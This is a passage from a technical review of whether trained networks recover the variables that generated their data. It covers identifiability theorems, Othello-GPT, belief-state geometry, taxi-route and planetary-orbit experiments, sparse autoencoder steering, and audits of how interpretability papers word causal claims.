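If the representations have M dimensions, M different choices of y give M equations. Solving them shows that f₁(x) is a fixed matrix times f₂(x).

This requires at least M + 1 possible outputs, with weight vectors that differ in M independent directions. Language models have enough tokens to make this plausible. ResNet50, a common image classifier, does not meet the condition when trained on ImageNet, because its last representation has 2,048 dimensions and ImageNet has only 1,000 classes.

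Real networks never agree exactly, but Roeder and colleagues found that their representations came closer to matching, up to a linear map, with more data, larger networks and longer training. However, *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result that two models can have different representations even when their predictions are nearly the same, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

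Roeder and colleagues' proof does not address what generated the data. Networks that predict A from B learn the same rule whether A causes B or B causes A, if the joint distribution is the same. If a hundred such networks agree, the rule is less likely to be an accident of one training run, but their agreement is not evidence about which variable is the cause.

Nelson and colleagues call agreement across training runs "statistical identifiability" and a match with the process that generated the data "structural identifiability". They extend statistical identifiability to earlier layers. If the later layers roughly preserve distances, two training runs give nearly the same representation up to rotation, reflection and shift. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions that vary independently, can often remove the rotation. It cannot if the components are normally distributed,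 because rotation can leave them independent.

To show that an autoencoder also matches the generator, Nelson and colleagues must assume that the data-generating process roughly preserves distances too, and that the autoencoder reconstructs its data perfectly. The method can be useful even when nobody can check these assumptions. In a model trained on microscope images of cells, ICA separated biological differences from technical differences between batches, which substantially improved results on new data.

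### Treating the world as a second network

The proof that two networks agree also works if the world takes the place of one of them, provided that the world has the same mathematical form. This explains the result for classifiers in Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*. (Cross-entropy is the usual training loss for classifiers, and penalises low probabilities for the correct class.)

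They assume that the hidden variables behind an image form a point z on a sphere of radius 1. Each class c has a central point v_c, and the images in that class come from points scattered around it with density proportional to exp(κ v_c · z). A larger κ gives a tighter cluster. A continuous function maps each z to a different image.

If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives class c a probability proportional to exp(κ v_c · z). A classifier's output has the same form, with f(x) in place of z. If the classifier fits perfectly, f(x) must therefore be a linear function of z, as long as the vectors v_c point in enough different directions.

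The labels need not be meaningful. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for training in which each image and its altered copies form a separate class. The result depends heavily on assumptions about how images cluster.

They tested the result for ordinary classifiers on simulated data with 100 classes, measuring how well a linear map from the learned representation predicted the true hidden variables.

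| Hidden variables | Distribution around each class centre | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | As assumed, κ = 10 | 99.8% |
| 20 | As assumed, κ = 10 | 82.1% |
| 5 | As assumed, κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| 5 | Normal (violates the assumption) | 99.6% |
| 5 | Laplace (violates the assumption) | 85.4% |

The theorem describes the best possible classifier, so a trained classifier can recover the causes poorly even when every assumption about the data holds. A classifier can also recover causes when an assumption is violated. In one example, a network was trained only to predict the category of an object in computer-generated images. A linear map from its representation predicted the object's size with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.21 from the raw pixels.

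Nobody knows the true hidden variables behind photographs, so Reizinger and colleagues used people's labels instead. They could predict most of these labels better than chance from two trained networks. They could also predict some of them, such as whether a picture was darker, from untrained networks or raw pixels.

Recovery up to a linear map can leave the variables mixed. Suppose that z₁ is an object's size and z₂ its brightness, and that a network stores z₁ + z₂ in one unit and z₁ − z₂ in another. This network satisfies the theorem, and a linear probe can recover size exactly by halving the sum of the two units. But adding 1 to the first unit has the same effect as raising both size and brightness by ½. The theorem also doesn't determine whether the generator used size and brightness or their sum and difference, or whether size affects brightness.

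### Predicting the next token

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume a generator better suited to text. Discrete concepts c, such as topic and tone, generate both the text so far, x, and the next token, y:

p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c),

where the sum covers every combination of concepts. The concepts can affect one another in any pattern without loops. But if we know all the concepts, the text so far gives no further help in predicting the next token. This is a strong assumption. In a half-finished word, for example, even the letters already written would have to count among the concepts.

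Liu and colleagues show that the final representation of a model that predicts perfectly is then approximately

f(x) ≈ A[log p(cᵢ | x)] + b,

where the bracket lists the log probability of every combination cᵢ, A is a matrix and b is constant. If the only concepts are whether a text is in French and whether it is positive, the list has four entries. Apart from a technical condition that keeps probabilities from differing by large factors, the result requires that

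- enough tokens have weight vectors that differ in independent directions, as in the theorem about two networks
- the text and the next token together almost determine the concepts
- for the tokens used in the proof, learning which of them came next barely changes the probabilities of the concepts.

Liu and colleagues find the last condition intuitive because each concept can lead to many different tokens. But it is awkward, because if knowing which of these tokens came next tells us almost nothing about the concepts, then the concepts have almost no influence on which one comes next. The condition is unnecessary if the text and next token determine the concepts completely, but real text is often ambiguous.

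Even if every condition holds, the representation contains the probability of each concept given the text, which can differ from the concept's true value. If a furious diner writes a sarcastic review that 90% of readers would take as praise, a perfect predictor might represent a positive tone as 90% likely. The diner's anger generated the review, but no predictor can recover it from words that a happy diner could also have written.

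The linear map can also discard information. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, so A cannot be inverted if the representation has a few thousand dimensions. Researchers could not, in general, recover the probability of a single concept from the representation. Liu and colleagues leave methods for unmixing concepts to future work.

Liu and colleagues show that if two texts differ in only one concept, the difference between their representations depends approximately on that concept alone. This would help explain why steering vectors and linear probes often work. The result requires pairs of texts that differ in exactly one concept, which Liu and colleagues say are hard even for people to write.

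Liu and colleagues tested pairs for 27 such concepts in several families of language models. They found that the directions separating each pair matched the directions learned by linear classifiers. The classifiers learned from the same pairs, so this match is weak evidence for the assumed generator. Liu and colleagues also compared the classifiers' estimates with features from four kinds of sparse autoencoder. The average correlation was below 0.8 for each kind, where 1 would be perfect recovery.

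### Where the extra information comes from

None of these theorems makes it possible to tell from a single dataset which of two processes produced it, if both were equally likely to do so. The theorems that identify the process that generated the data rely on further information about the world or about the agent's success in it.

| Result | What it adds to the data | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
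| Robust agents (Richens and Everitt) | Success after interventions on every relevant variable | Whether training can produce such an agent, and whether the agent uses the causal model |
| General agents (Richens and colleagues) | Success at many goals that take several steps | Causes within a time step, and whether the agent uses the world model |
| Agreement between networks (Roeder and colleagues) | Nothing about the generator | What generated the data |
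| Classifiers (Reizinger and colleagues) | Hidden variables that cluster on a sphere | Which linear mixtures are the true variables, and how they affect one another |
| Next-token prediction (Liu and colleagues) | Discrete concepts that the text nearly determines | The probabilities of single concepts, and how concepts affect one another |

The argument that capable models recover causes is therefore strongest when "capable" means succeeding under conditions where a wrong causal model would cause errors. An agent passes such a test if it keeps betting well after the owner changes the noise level. Perfect predictions of undisturbed evenings don't show that a model of any size has recovered the causes, because it would predict those evenings equally well if the causes ran the other way.

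## Experiments on data whose generating variables are known

Theorems describe ideal agents and perfect predictors. To find out what ordinary training produces, researchers can write a program that generates data, record every variable it uses, and train a network on the data. They can then compare the network's representations with the recorded variables, and edit the representations to see how the output changes.

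Only the comparison between the probe's readings and the program's record gives evidence about what generated the data. If the readings always agree with a variable in the record, the network encodes a generating variable. The edit shows whether the network also uses that variable.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The position on the board therefore determines which moves are legal.

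Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained one transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. Both learned to predict the next move from a list of squares, without seeing a board or the rules. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games and 5.17% after training on championship games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

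They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Non-linear probes on the network trained on random games had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights.

To test whether the network uses this representation, Li and colleagues edited it:

1. They chose a partial game and one square, for example a square with a white disc.
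2. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe reported a black disc there. They repeated this at each later layer, because the network partly undid a single edit.
3. They worked out which moves would be legal on the edited board. If there were eight, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out.

Over 1,000 edited boards that could occur in a real game, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its unedited predictions. Over 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the edits cut the average from 2.59 to 0.06. These impossible boards provide the best evidence, because the network cannot have memorised moves for positions that never occur.

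The linear probes had failed because they were trained to distinguish black discs from white ones rather than the current player's discs from the opponent's. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), a linear probe for black, white or empty was right about 75% of the time on the same network, while one for whose disc it was reached 99.6%. Nanda and colleagues could then change a disc's owner in the network's representation by adding a single vector at each layer, which cut the average errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

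A program that generates Othello games could store the colour of each piece and keep track of whose turn it is. Another could label the pieces "mine" and "theirs" and swap the labels after every move. Both programs would produce the same games, so the network's coding is not evidence about which one Li and colleagues used. The experiments show that the network recovered the board position, apart from the choice between these two ways of labelling it.

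The Othello experiments also do not show how the network gets from the moves to the board, or from the board to a prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Most empty squares become legal moves as the board fills up, so the network may be able to predict legal moves without first computing the whole board. But editing the board representation still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors, which suggests that the network also uses the board to make predictions. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that found "bags of heuristics," or many separate rules of thumb, in an Othello network. A representation built from such rules still represents the board, but it could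 be wrong in positions the rules don't cover.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, spanning more than one architecture, on Othello and found highly similar board features in all of them.

A network that uses the board to predict moves may not use it to learn a new task. Vafa and colleagues tested this by giving every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuning networks on a few labelled games. A network that learns new tasks through the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, their transformer scored 0.703 on this test, and an untrained one scored 0.708. For telling different positions apart, their transformer scored 0.624, worse than the untrained network's 0.843. When they fine-tuned networks to output the board itself,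 the boards often contained mistakes but still had the right set of legal moves.

### Probabilities over a hidden state

In Othello, the moves so far determine the board. Other generators have hidden states that their output does not fully reveal. For example, a hidden Markov model moves between such states at random and emits a token at each step.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a process that cycles through three states. It emits 0 in state A, 1 in state B, and 0 or 1 with equal probability in state C, then returns to A. An observer who knows these rules but not where the sequence started can work out the probability of each state.

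| Tokens seen | Probabilities that the process is now in A, B and C | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ½ |
| 1 | ⅓, 0, ⅔ | ⅓ |
| 1, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

After 1 and 0, the process is in either A or B. A network that has seen only these tokens computes the same activations in both cases, so it can encode at most the observer's probabilities for A and B, not the actual state.

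Shai and colleagues found these probabilities in small transformers. They trained one on a process with three hidden states, for which the observer's possible probabilities form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activations reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which probabilities went with which input, the fractal disappeared.

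Another transformer learned sequences in which every third bit is 1 if exactly one of the two random bits before it is 1. An observer of this process can hold 36 different sets of probabilities, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between these sets of probabilities closely (R² = 0.95) and the distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept information that matters only for later tokens. The match appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all layers.

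The observer's probabilities are not generating variables, because the process is in only one state at any time and never computes those probabilities. A network can therefore encode the best possible information about the process without encoding any variable the process used.

The match also does not identify a single generator. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same sequences. They expect networks to encode probabilities over the states of a minimal model, but they did not test whether the network uses these probabilities to update its predictions. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks and uses it to interpret how attention moves information in transformers.

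### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A network can predict its data very well without showing any sign that it has recovered the generator. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on directions through Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as "north" or "southwest". The three sets of routes were shortest paths, shortest paths under varying traffic, and random walks.

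Nearly all the networks' top predictions were legal turns, but a high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence of what a network has learned. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that had no information about the board and chose columns at random would make a legal move over 99% of the time.

They therefore added two tests based on longer sequences. In the compression test, two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, so the network should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the two routes lead to different situations, and if a continuation is legal after only one route, the network should accept it only after that route.

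The network trained on random walks passed the distinction test almost perfectly but failed the compression test about half the time. The map that Vafa and colleagues drew from its routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true street map.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, September 2026) examined the activations of the same networks and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. For 99.6% of intersections, the researchers could tell from that network's activations, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. Given a position and a turn, a linear probe could also identify the next intersection for 89.2% of the streets tested.

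They then edited the network's representation of the taxi's position. For example, if the taxi was one move west of its destination, they might replace its encoded position with one a move south of the destination, which changed the correct turn from east to north. In 200 tests, the network chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time. It never chose that turn without an edit, and chose it only 8% of the time when the edit used randomly chosen intersections.

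In the table below, the first three columns of results come from Vafa and colleagues, and the last two from Beckmann and colleagues.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes when random detours replace 75% of turns | Intersections decodable | Streets decodable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
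| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 74% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

Beckmann and colleagues trace the random-walk network's errors to losing track of the taxi's position. The network packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activation space, so their representations overlap. Late in a long ride and far from the destination, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and another intersection's representation can become stronger. The network may then choose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position.

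In all 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, including the 94 that failed it, they could read the correct shared intersection after both routes. When they strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Strengthening the position would have helped much less if the network's map had been wrong.

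This result weakens the 2024 conclusion for random walks but supports it for the other networks. The shortest-path network produced the true shortest route 97% of the time, yet Beckmann and colleagues found little trace of most intersections in its activations. Predicting those routes well evidently did not require a complete map. The random-walk data covered more of the ways a taxi can travel, but it also contained about 30 times as many sequences as the shortest-path data, so we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

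### Planetary orbits

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues used planetary motion to ask whether a network that predicts well has found the law behind its data. They simulated solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of planets' positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. In Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², the force depends on the two masses and the distance r between them. They used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's force predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and it found a different formula each time. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not contain the distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

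This test shows what the network could learn easily, which may be less than its activations contain. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own vector, initially random, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the network directly and found that it had learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could not compute the force.

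Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simulated orbits with ordinary numerical coordinates. They varied how many past positions the network received as input, then used linear probes to look for forces and the shape of the orbit's ellipse.

| Past positions visible | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the network with the short view Newtonian and the one with the long view Keplerian, after the astronomer who found that planets move in ellipses. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions without representing the force any better. They used only probes, so the experiment does not show that either network uses the quantities it encodes.

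The simulator used both kinds of quantity to create an orbit. It first drew the size, elongation and orientation of an ellipse at random, then used the force to calculate the planet's motion. Even when the program is known, "the variables that generated the data" could therefore mean the ellipse or the forces. The network's access to the past affected which it encoded more accurately.

### Four concepts in generated sentences

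Language offers many more concepts that could be confused with one another. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, wrote a grammar that generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. The grammar first chose four concepts:

- voice: active or passive
- tense: present or past
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
- domain: news, science, fantasy or other.

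It then chose words to fit. "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for example, is active, present, positive and about science.

Mueller and colleagues ran these sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, without changing the models' weights. They used the concept labels to train linear probes, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) without labels. Standard ReLU SAEs are trained with a penalty on active features, and Top-K SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. SpADE relies on weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged in the activations. They also trained sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of sentences.

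Science and positive sentiment were uncorrelated in the first training set. Mueller and colleagues repeated the training with correlations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. The two concepts were always uncorrelated in the test sentences, so a feature that mixed science with positive sentiment would score badly.

#### Recovering the concepts

Their main recovery score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For each value of each concept, such as "past tense", they found the feature that correlated best with the label in the training sentences. They then measured its correlation with the label in the test sentences and averaged the results. A score of 1 means that single features recover every concept, up to order and scale.

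Probes did best by a wide margin until the correlation reached 0.9, when their scores dropped sharply. Top-K and sparse shift autoencoders were generally the best of the methods that learned without labels. Scores for the probes and SpADE stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then fell, while scores for sparse shift autoencoders stayed steady even at 1. Mueller and colleagues attribute this stability to the method's identifiability theorem, but that theorem does not cover concepts that always change together. The average may have stayed steady partly because many concept values remained uncorrelated.

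To find out why the MCC was not higher, they used four more scores:

| Score | High if |
|---|---|
| Disentanglement | Each feature helps to predict only one concept |
| Completeness | One feature is enough to predict each concept |
| Informativeness | A classifier can recover the concepts from all the features together |
| Explicitness | A very simple classifier can do so |

A feature's disentanglement score is 1 + Σ p log p, where p is the share of the feature's predictive importance that belongs to each concept. With four concepts and logarithms to base 4, the score is 1 for a feature that predicts only tense, ½ for one equally important for tense and voice, and 0 for one equally important for all four. Completeness applies the same formula to a single concept, with p as each feature's share of the importance in predicting it.

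All the SAEs scored highly on every measure except completeness. Most features tracked a single concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe for a concept generally improved little after about ten features.

#### Steering the concepts

Since most features predicted only one concept, Mueller and colleagues expected steering to be selective. For each concept value, they set the feature that correlated best with it to five times that feature's highest activation in the training sentences, then used probes on the model's last layer to measure the change in every concept.

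Steering usually increased the intended concept, but it often changed several others too. Mueller and colleagues define selectivity as the size of the intended effect divided by the summed sizes of the effects on the other three concepts, so a score of 1 means the side effects are as large in total as the intended effect. The table shows the average scores.

| Type of SAE | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
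|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Steering towards positive sentiment could affect eight values of the other concepts. With a selectivity of 0.29, the average effect on each would be 43% as large as the intended effect. The best single feature, from a sparse shift autoencoder on Pythia, had a selectivity of 1.29, so its side effects added up to more than three-quarters of its intended effect. Higher correlations in the training sentences did not consistently make steering less selective.

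A related score measures how far each concept responds only to its own feature. Its averages ranged from 0.23 to 0.76. Mueller and colleagues also tried choosing the features with the largest estimated effect on each concept rather than the highest correlation with it. This increased the effects of steering but made it slightly less selective.

When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so the side effects did not come from features interfering with one another. For example, if steering a science feature raises positive sentiment by 2 units and steering a positivity feature raises it by 5, steering both would raise it by 7. The combined effect is predictable from the separate ones, but steering the science feature still has a side effect on sentiment.

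Some of the side effects may come from the strength of the steering, which pushes a feature to five times its maximum, a level that sentences like those in the training set never produce. The comparison between types of SAE is also imperfect, because Mueller and colleagues trained the sparse shift autoencoders on the last layer and the others on a middle layer. Despite these problems, the experiments still show that steering a feature can change several generating variables even when the feature closely matches one of them.

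### What carries over to natural text

Pythia and Gemma were trained on ordinary text, not on text generated by the grammar. The study by Mueller and colleagues therefore tests whether methods can recover the variables that generated a model's inputs, and its scores are not evidence of what generated the models' training data. Nobody has a list of the variables that generated natural text to compare results with, and people's labels record only how readers understood a sentence.

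The methods carry over to some extent, since public SAEs trained on large collections of natural text recovered the four concepts about as well as the best SAEs trained on the generated sentences. But the test sentences came from the grammar, which varied only those four simple concepts and used a narrow range of language. The failures are probably more informative than the successes. If steering affects several concepts even when there are only four, all labelled, then a claim of selective steering in natural text needs measurements of many concepts besides the target.

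Researchers can also give a language model a problem whose state they know. Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about the seating of three people, in which each clue rules out some arrangements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues only 21% of the time. Given the results on taxi routes, we should not conclude that GPT-4 had no representation of the possible arrangements, since it might have had one and used it unreliably. Only an examination of its activations could distinguish a missing representation from one used unreliably.

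The hidden Markov results are harder to extend to natural text. Shai and colleagues note that a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states could generate any set of token sequences, including natural text. But nobody can calculate the right probabilities over those states, so researchers can't compare them with a language model's activations. The probabilities would also need more dimensions than the activations have, so a language model could only encode a compressed version of them.

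We only partly know what generated championship Othello games, because we know the rules but not how the players chose among legal moves. The network trained on those games did much worse than the one trained on random games. When two openings led to the same board, it usually treated them differently, and it failed as soon as Vafa and colleagues forced unexpected moves. The players' strategies may have made the board harder to learn, but the network was also trained on less than 1% as many games. Training a network on an equally small set of random games would help separate these explanations.

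## How strongly interpretability papers word their claims

A probe, a patching experiment and a comparison with a known generator support different claims, but papers often use the same verbs to describe their results. "The model encodes tense" can mean that a classifier can read tense from the activations, that the model relies on it, or that the model has recovered a variable that shaped its text. Some writers also make strong claims about what a single method can show. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, says that activation patching allows "definitive causal claims". Two groups have checked how well such wording fits the evidence.

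### A count of strong claims

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers published between 2021 and 2026. They placed each claim on Pearl's ladder twice, once for what the method can establish and once for what the wording suggests.

| Rung | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Probing, recording which SAE features are active | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from" |
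| Intervention | Patching, ablation, steering | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| Counterfactual | Tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit" |

If researchers train a probe and write that a model "encodes" tense, their wording is on the third rung, two rungs above their method. If they patch an attention head and write that it "mediates" a behaviour, their wording and method are on the same rung.

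One claim rested on conceptual analysis and received no score. Of the 185 scored claims, 86 had no gap, 76 had a gap of one rung and 23 had a gap of two. So readers could take 53.5% of the scored claims to mean more than the method supports (95% confidence interval 44–63%). This rate averaged 64% for papers on circuits and 35% for applied papers. It was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere, so lack of space does not seem to be the reason for the gaps.

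A gap does not mean that a finding is wrong. One paper that Joshi and colleagues used to calibrate their coding described its analysis of an algorithm as complete. They considered this claim stronger than the paper's methods allowed, but several groups had replicated the paper's results.

The coding also involved many debatable decisions. Joshi and colleagues counted "may encode" the same as "encodes", and they read "the circuit" as a claim of uniqueness, although it may only mean "the circuit we found". When they recoded the 12 claims whose gap came only from such conventions, the overall rate fell to 47.0%.

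Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main coding under human oversight, and a check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then coded all the claims again from identical instructions. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large, and was 41.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 this time. All seven assigned the same rung to the wording of only about a third of the claims. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for wording, which is below the researchers' threshold of 0.6.

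"About half" therefore comes from one reasonable coding of 50 papers, which the researchers chose to cover the main methods. It is not a good estimate for the whole field.

### Validation and identification

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence singles out the claimed cause. They first picked ten papers covering four kinds of method, and one person coded them. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. The other four did not state any.

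Lin and Liu found that papers often report a validation metric, such as how far a patch moved the output. Five of the ten papers used such a metric to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions this requires, and three others did this with caveats. The remaining two were critiques of methods.

Their slogan is "Validation is not identification," meaning that the metric measures what happened in the experiment, while the assumptions provide the reason to favour one mechanism over its rivals. For example, even a perfect patching score does not show that a direction carries a variable if the patch activates a dormant pathway.

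Calling an SAE feature one of the model's basic units also assumes that the choice of dictionary does not matter. But Lin and Liu cite a finding by Leask and colleagues that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one.

In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers using only the titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year. They also found no section on identification assumptions, but they could not have seen one without the full text. The evidence that papers lack such sections therefore comes almost entirely from the ten papers in the first audit.

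The two coders often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.56 for the type of claim in the abstract, 0.43 for whether a metric stood in for assumptions, and 0.26 for whether the paper disclosed any assumptions. Depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements, either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a metric in place of assumptions. They argue that the low agreement on disclosure supports their case, because coders would easily recognise clearly stated assumptions. But the low agreement could also mean that the coding rules were vague or that abstracts contain too little information to judge.

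Their proposed rule doesn't depend on these counts. It asks researchers who make a causal claim to

1. state in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association
2. name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe each one
4. test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or name a finding that would count against it
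5. discuss what remains of the conclusions if the main assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu apply the rule to a well-known GPT-2 circuit for the name-prediction task. Under the rule, the researchers who found the circuit would have had to state that it includes every pathway for the task, that patching activates no parallel circuit, and that their measure of the output captures the behaviour. Reviewers could then have asked about dormant pathways before publication, whereas the problem was raised only in a later paper.

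The rule follows a practice in econometrics, where researchers routinely state the assumptions behind a causal estimate. Economists still disagree, but critics can challenge specific assumptions. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the new sections could become boilerplate. The fourth requirement, to name a finding that would refute an assumption, is the best protection against this because it is hard to meet without thinking about whether the assumption is true.

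*What's your Use Case?*, a 2023 workshop paper, divided mechanistic claims by their place in the causal hierarchy and gave each kind its own evaluation. Barez and colleagues report recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible interpretability claims.

### "The mechanism" and "the model represents honesty"

Joshi and colleagues work through two common ways of overstating a result. In the first, researchers patch some components S, the behaviour changes, and they report that S is "the mechanism" for it. What they have shown is that the patch changes the output on average:

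E[p(y | do(h_S := h′), x)] ≠ E[p(y | x)],

where h_S is the representation in S, h′ is its replacement, and the average is over inputs x. This makes the patch sufficient to change the behaviour. It doesn't show that the behaviour needs S, or that no other components could do the same job.

In the XOR network with a spare unit, for example, the input (0, 0) gives a score of 0 and the answer 0. Copying H₁ from the run on (0, 1) raises the score to ½ and changes the answer to 1, so patching H₁ is sufficient. But H₃ can do the same job, so calling H₁ "the mechanism" would wrongly imply that it is necessary and unique.

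More experiments can support a stronger claim. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), evidence for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Such results would justify calling the circuit *a* mechanism, but calling it *the* mechanism also requires a search for alternative mechanisms.

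In the second case, researchers add a vector v to the activations, find that a chatbot becomes more honest, and report that "the model represents honesty". Their evidence is that p(y | do(h := h + αv)) changes with the steering strength α. Their claim goes beyond this evidence because it implies that v corresponds to a variable the model itself computes and uses to generate text.

If the honest answers used to build the vector were also more formal, researchers studying formality could have named the same vector "formality". Joshi and colleagues make the more general point that a label depends on the examples used for contrast. The researchers would need to separate the two traits, test the vector on other kinds of text, and gather evidence from unsteered runs. For example, they could show that the model's position along v changes when it starts to lie and that blocking this change affects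 what it writes.

### Can a rerun answer a counterfactual?

Joshi and colleagues put the average effect of patching on the second rung and necessity on the third. They give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". What would it have written if its fifth-layer activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in"? Following Pearl, they answer such questions in three steps:

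1. Infer the outside factors that produced the actual run.
2. Change the variable in question.
3. Work out the result with the outside factors held fixed.

They hold that standard patching performs only the second step and lacks the causal model needed for the others.

This seems too strict for a trained network. Pearl (2018) explains in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that experiments cannot answer counterfactual questions because nobody can take patients who received a drug and rerun the experiment on them without it. Researchers can do this with a network. Its computation is deterministic, so the input is the only outside factor, and they have a record of it. They also have all of the network's equations, and Pearl points out that a full set of structural equations is enough to answer every counterfactual question. Patching the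 fifth layer and finishing the run therefore completes all three steps.

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) also treats simple networks as deterministic causal models and carries out the three steps on them, but it changes the input instead of overwriting activations.

Comparing individual runs can reveal effects that cancel out in an average. Suppose a chatbot refuses 50 of 100 prompts. After an ablation, it answers 30 of the prompts it had refused and refuses 30 that it had answered. It still refuses 50, so the average effect is zero. A drug trial with this result could not distinguish a useless drug from one that helps some patients and harms equally many. The chatbot researcher can compare the two runs of each prompt and list the 60 on which the behaviour changed.

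Joshi and colleagues call S necessary if removing it changes the output on a given input, and rerunning the model can show whether it does. But they list as an open question when patching coincides with a counterfactual, so their position is less firm than their coding rules suggest.

But the answer depends on what replaces the removed value. On the input (0, 1), H₁ in the XOR network is 1, which is also its average over the four inputs. Setting it to 0 halves the network's score, while setting it to its average changes nothing.

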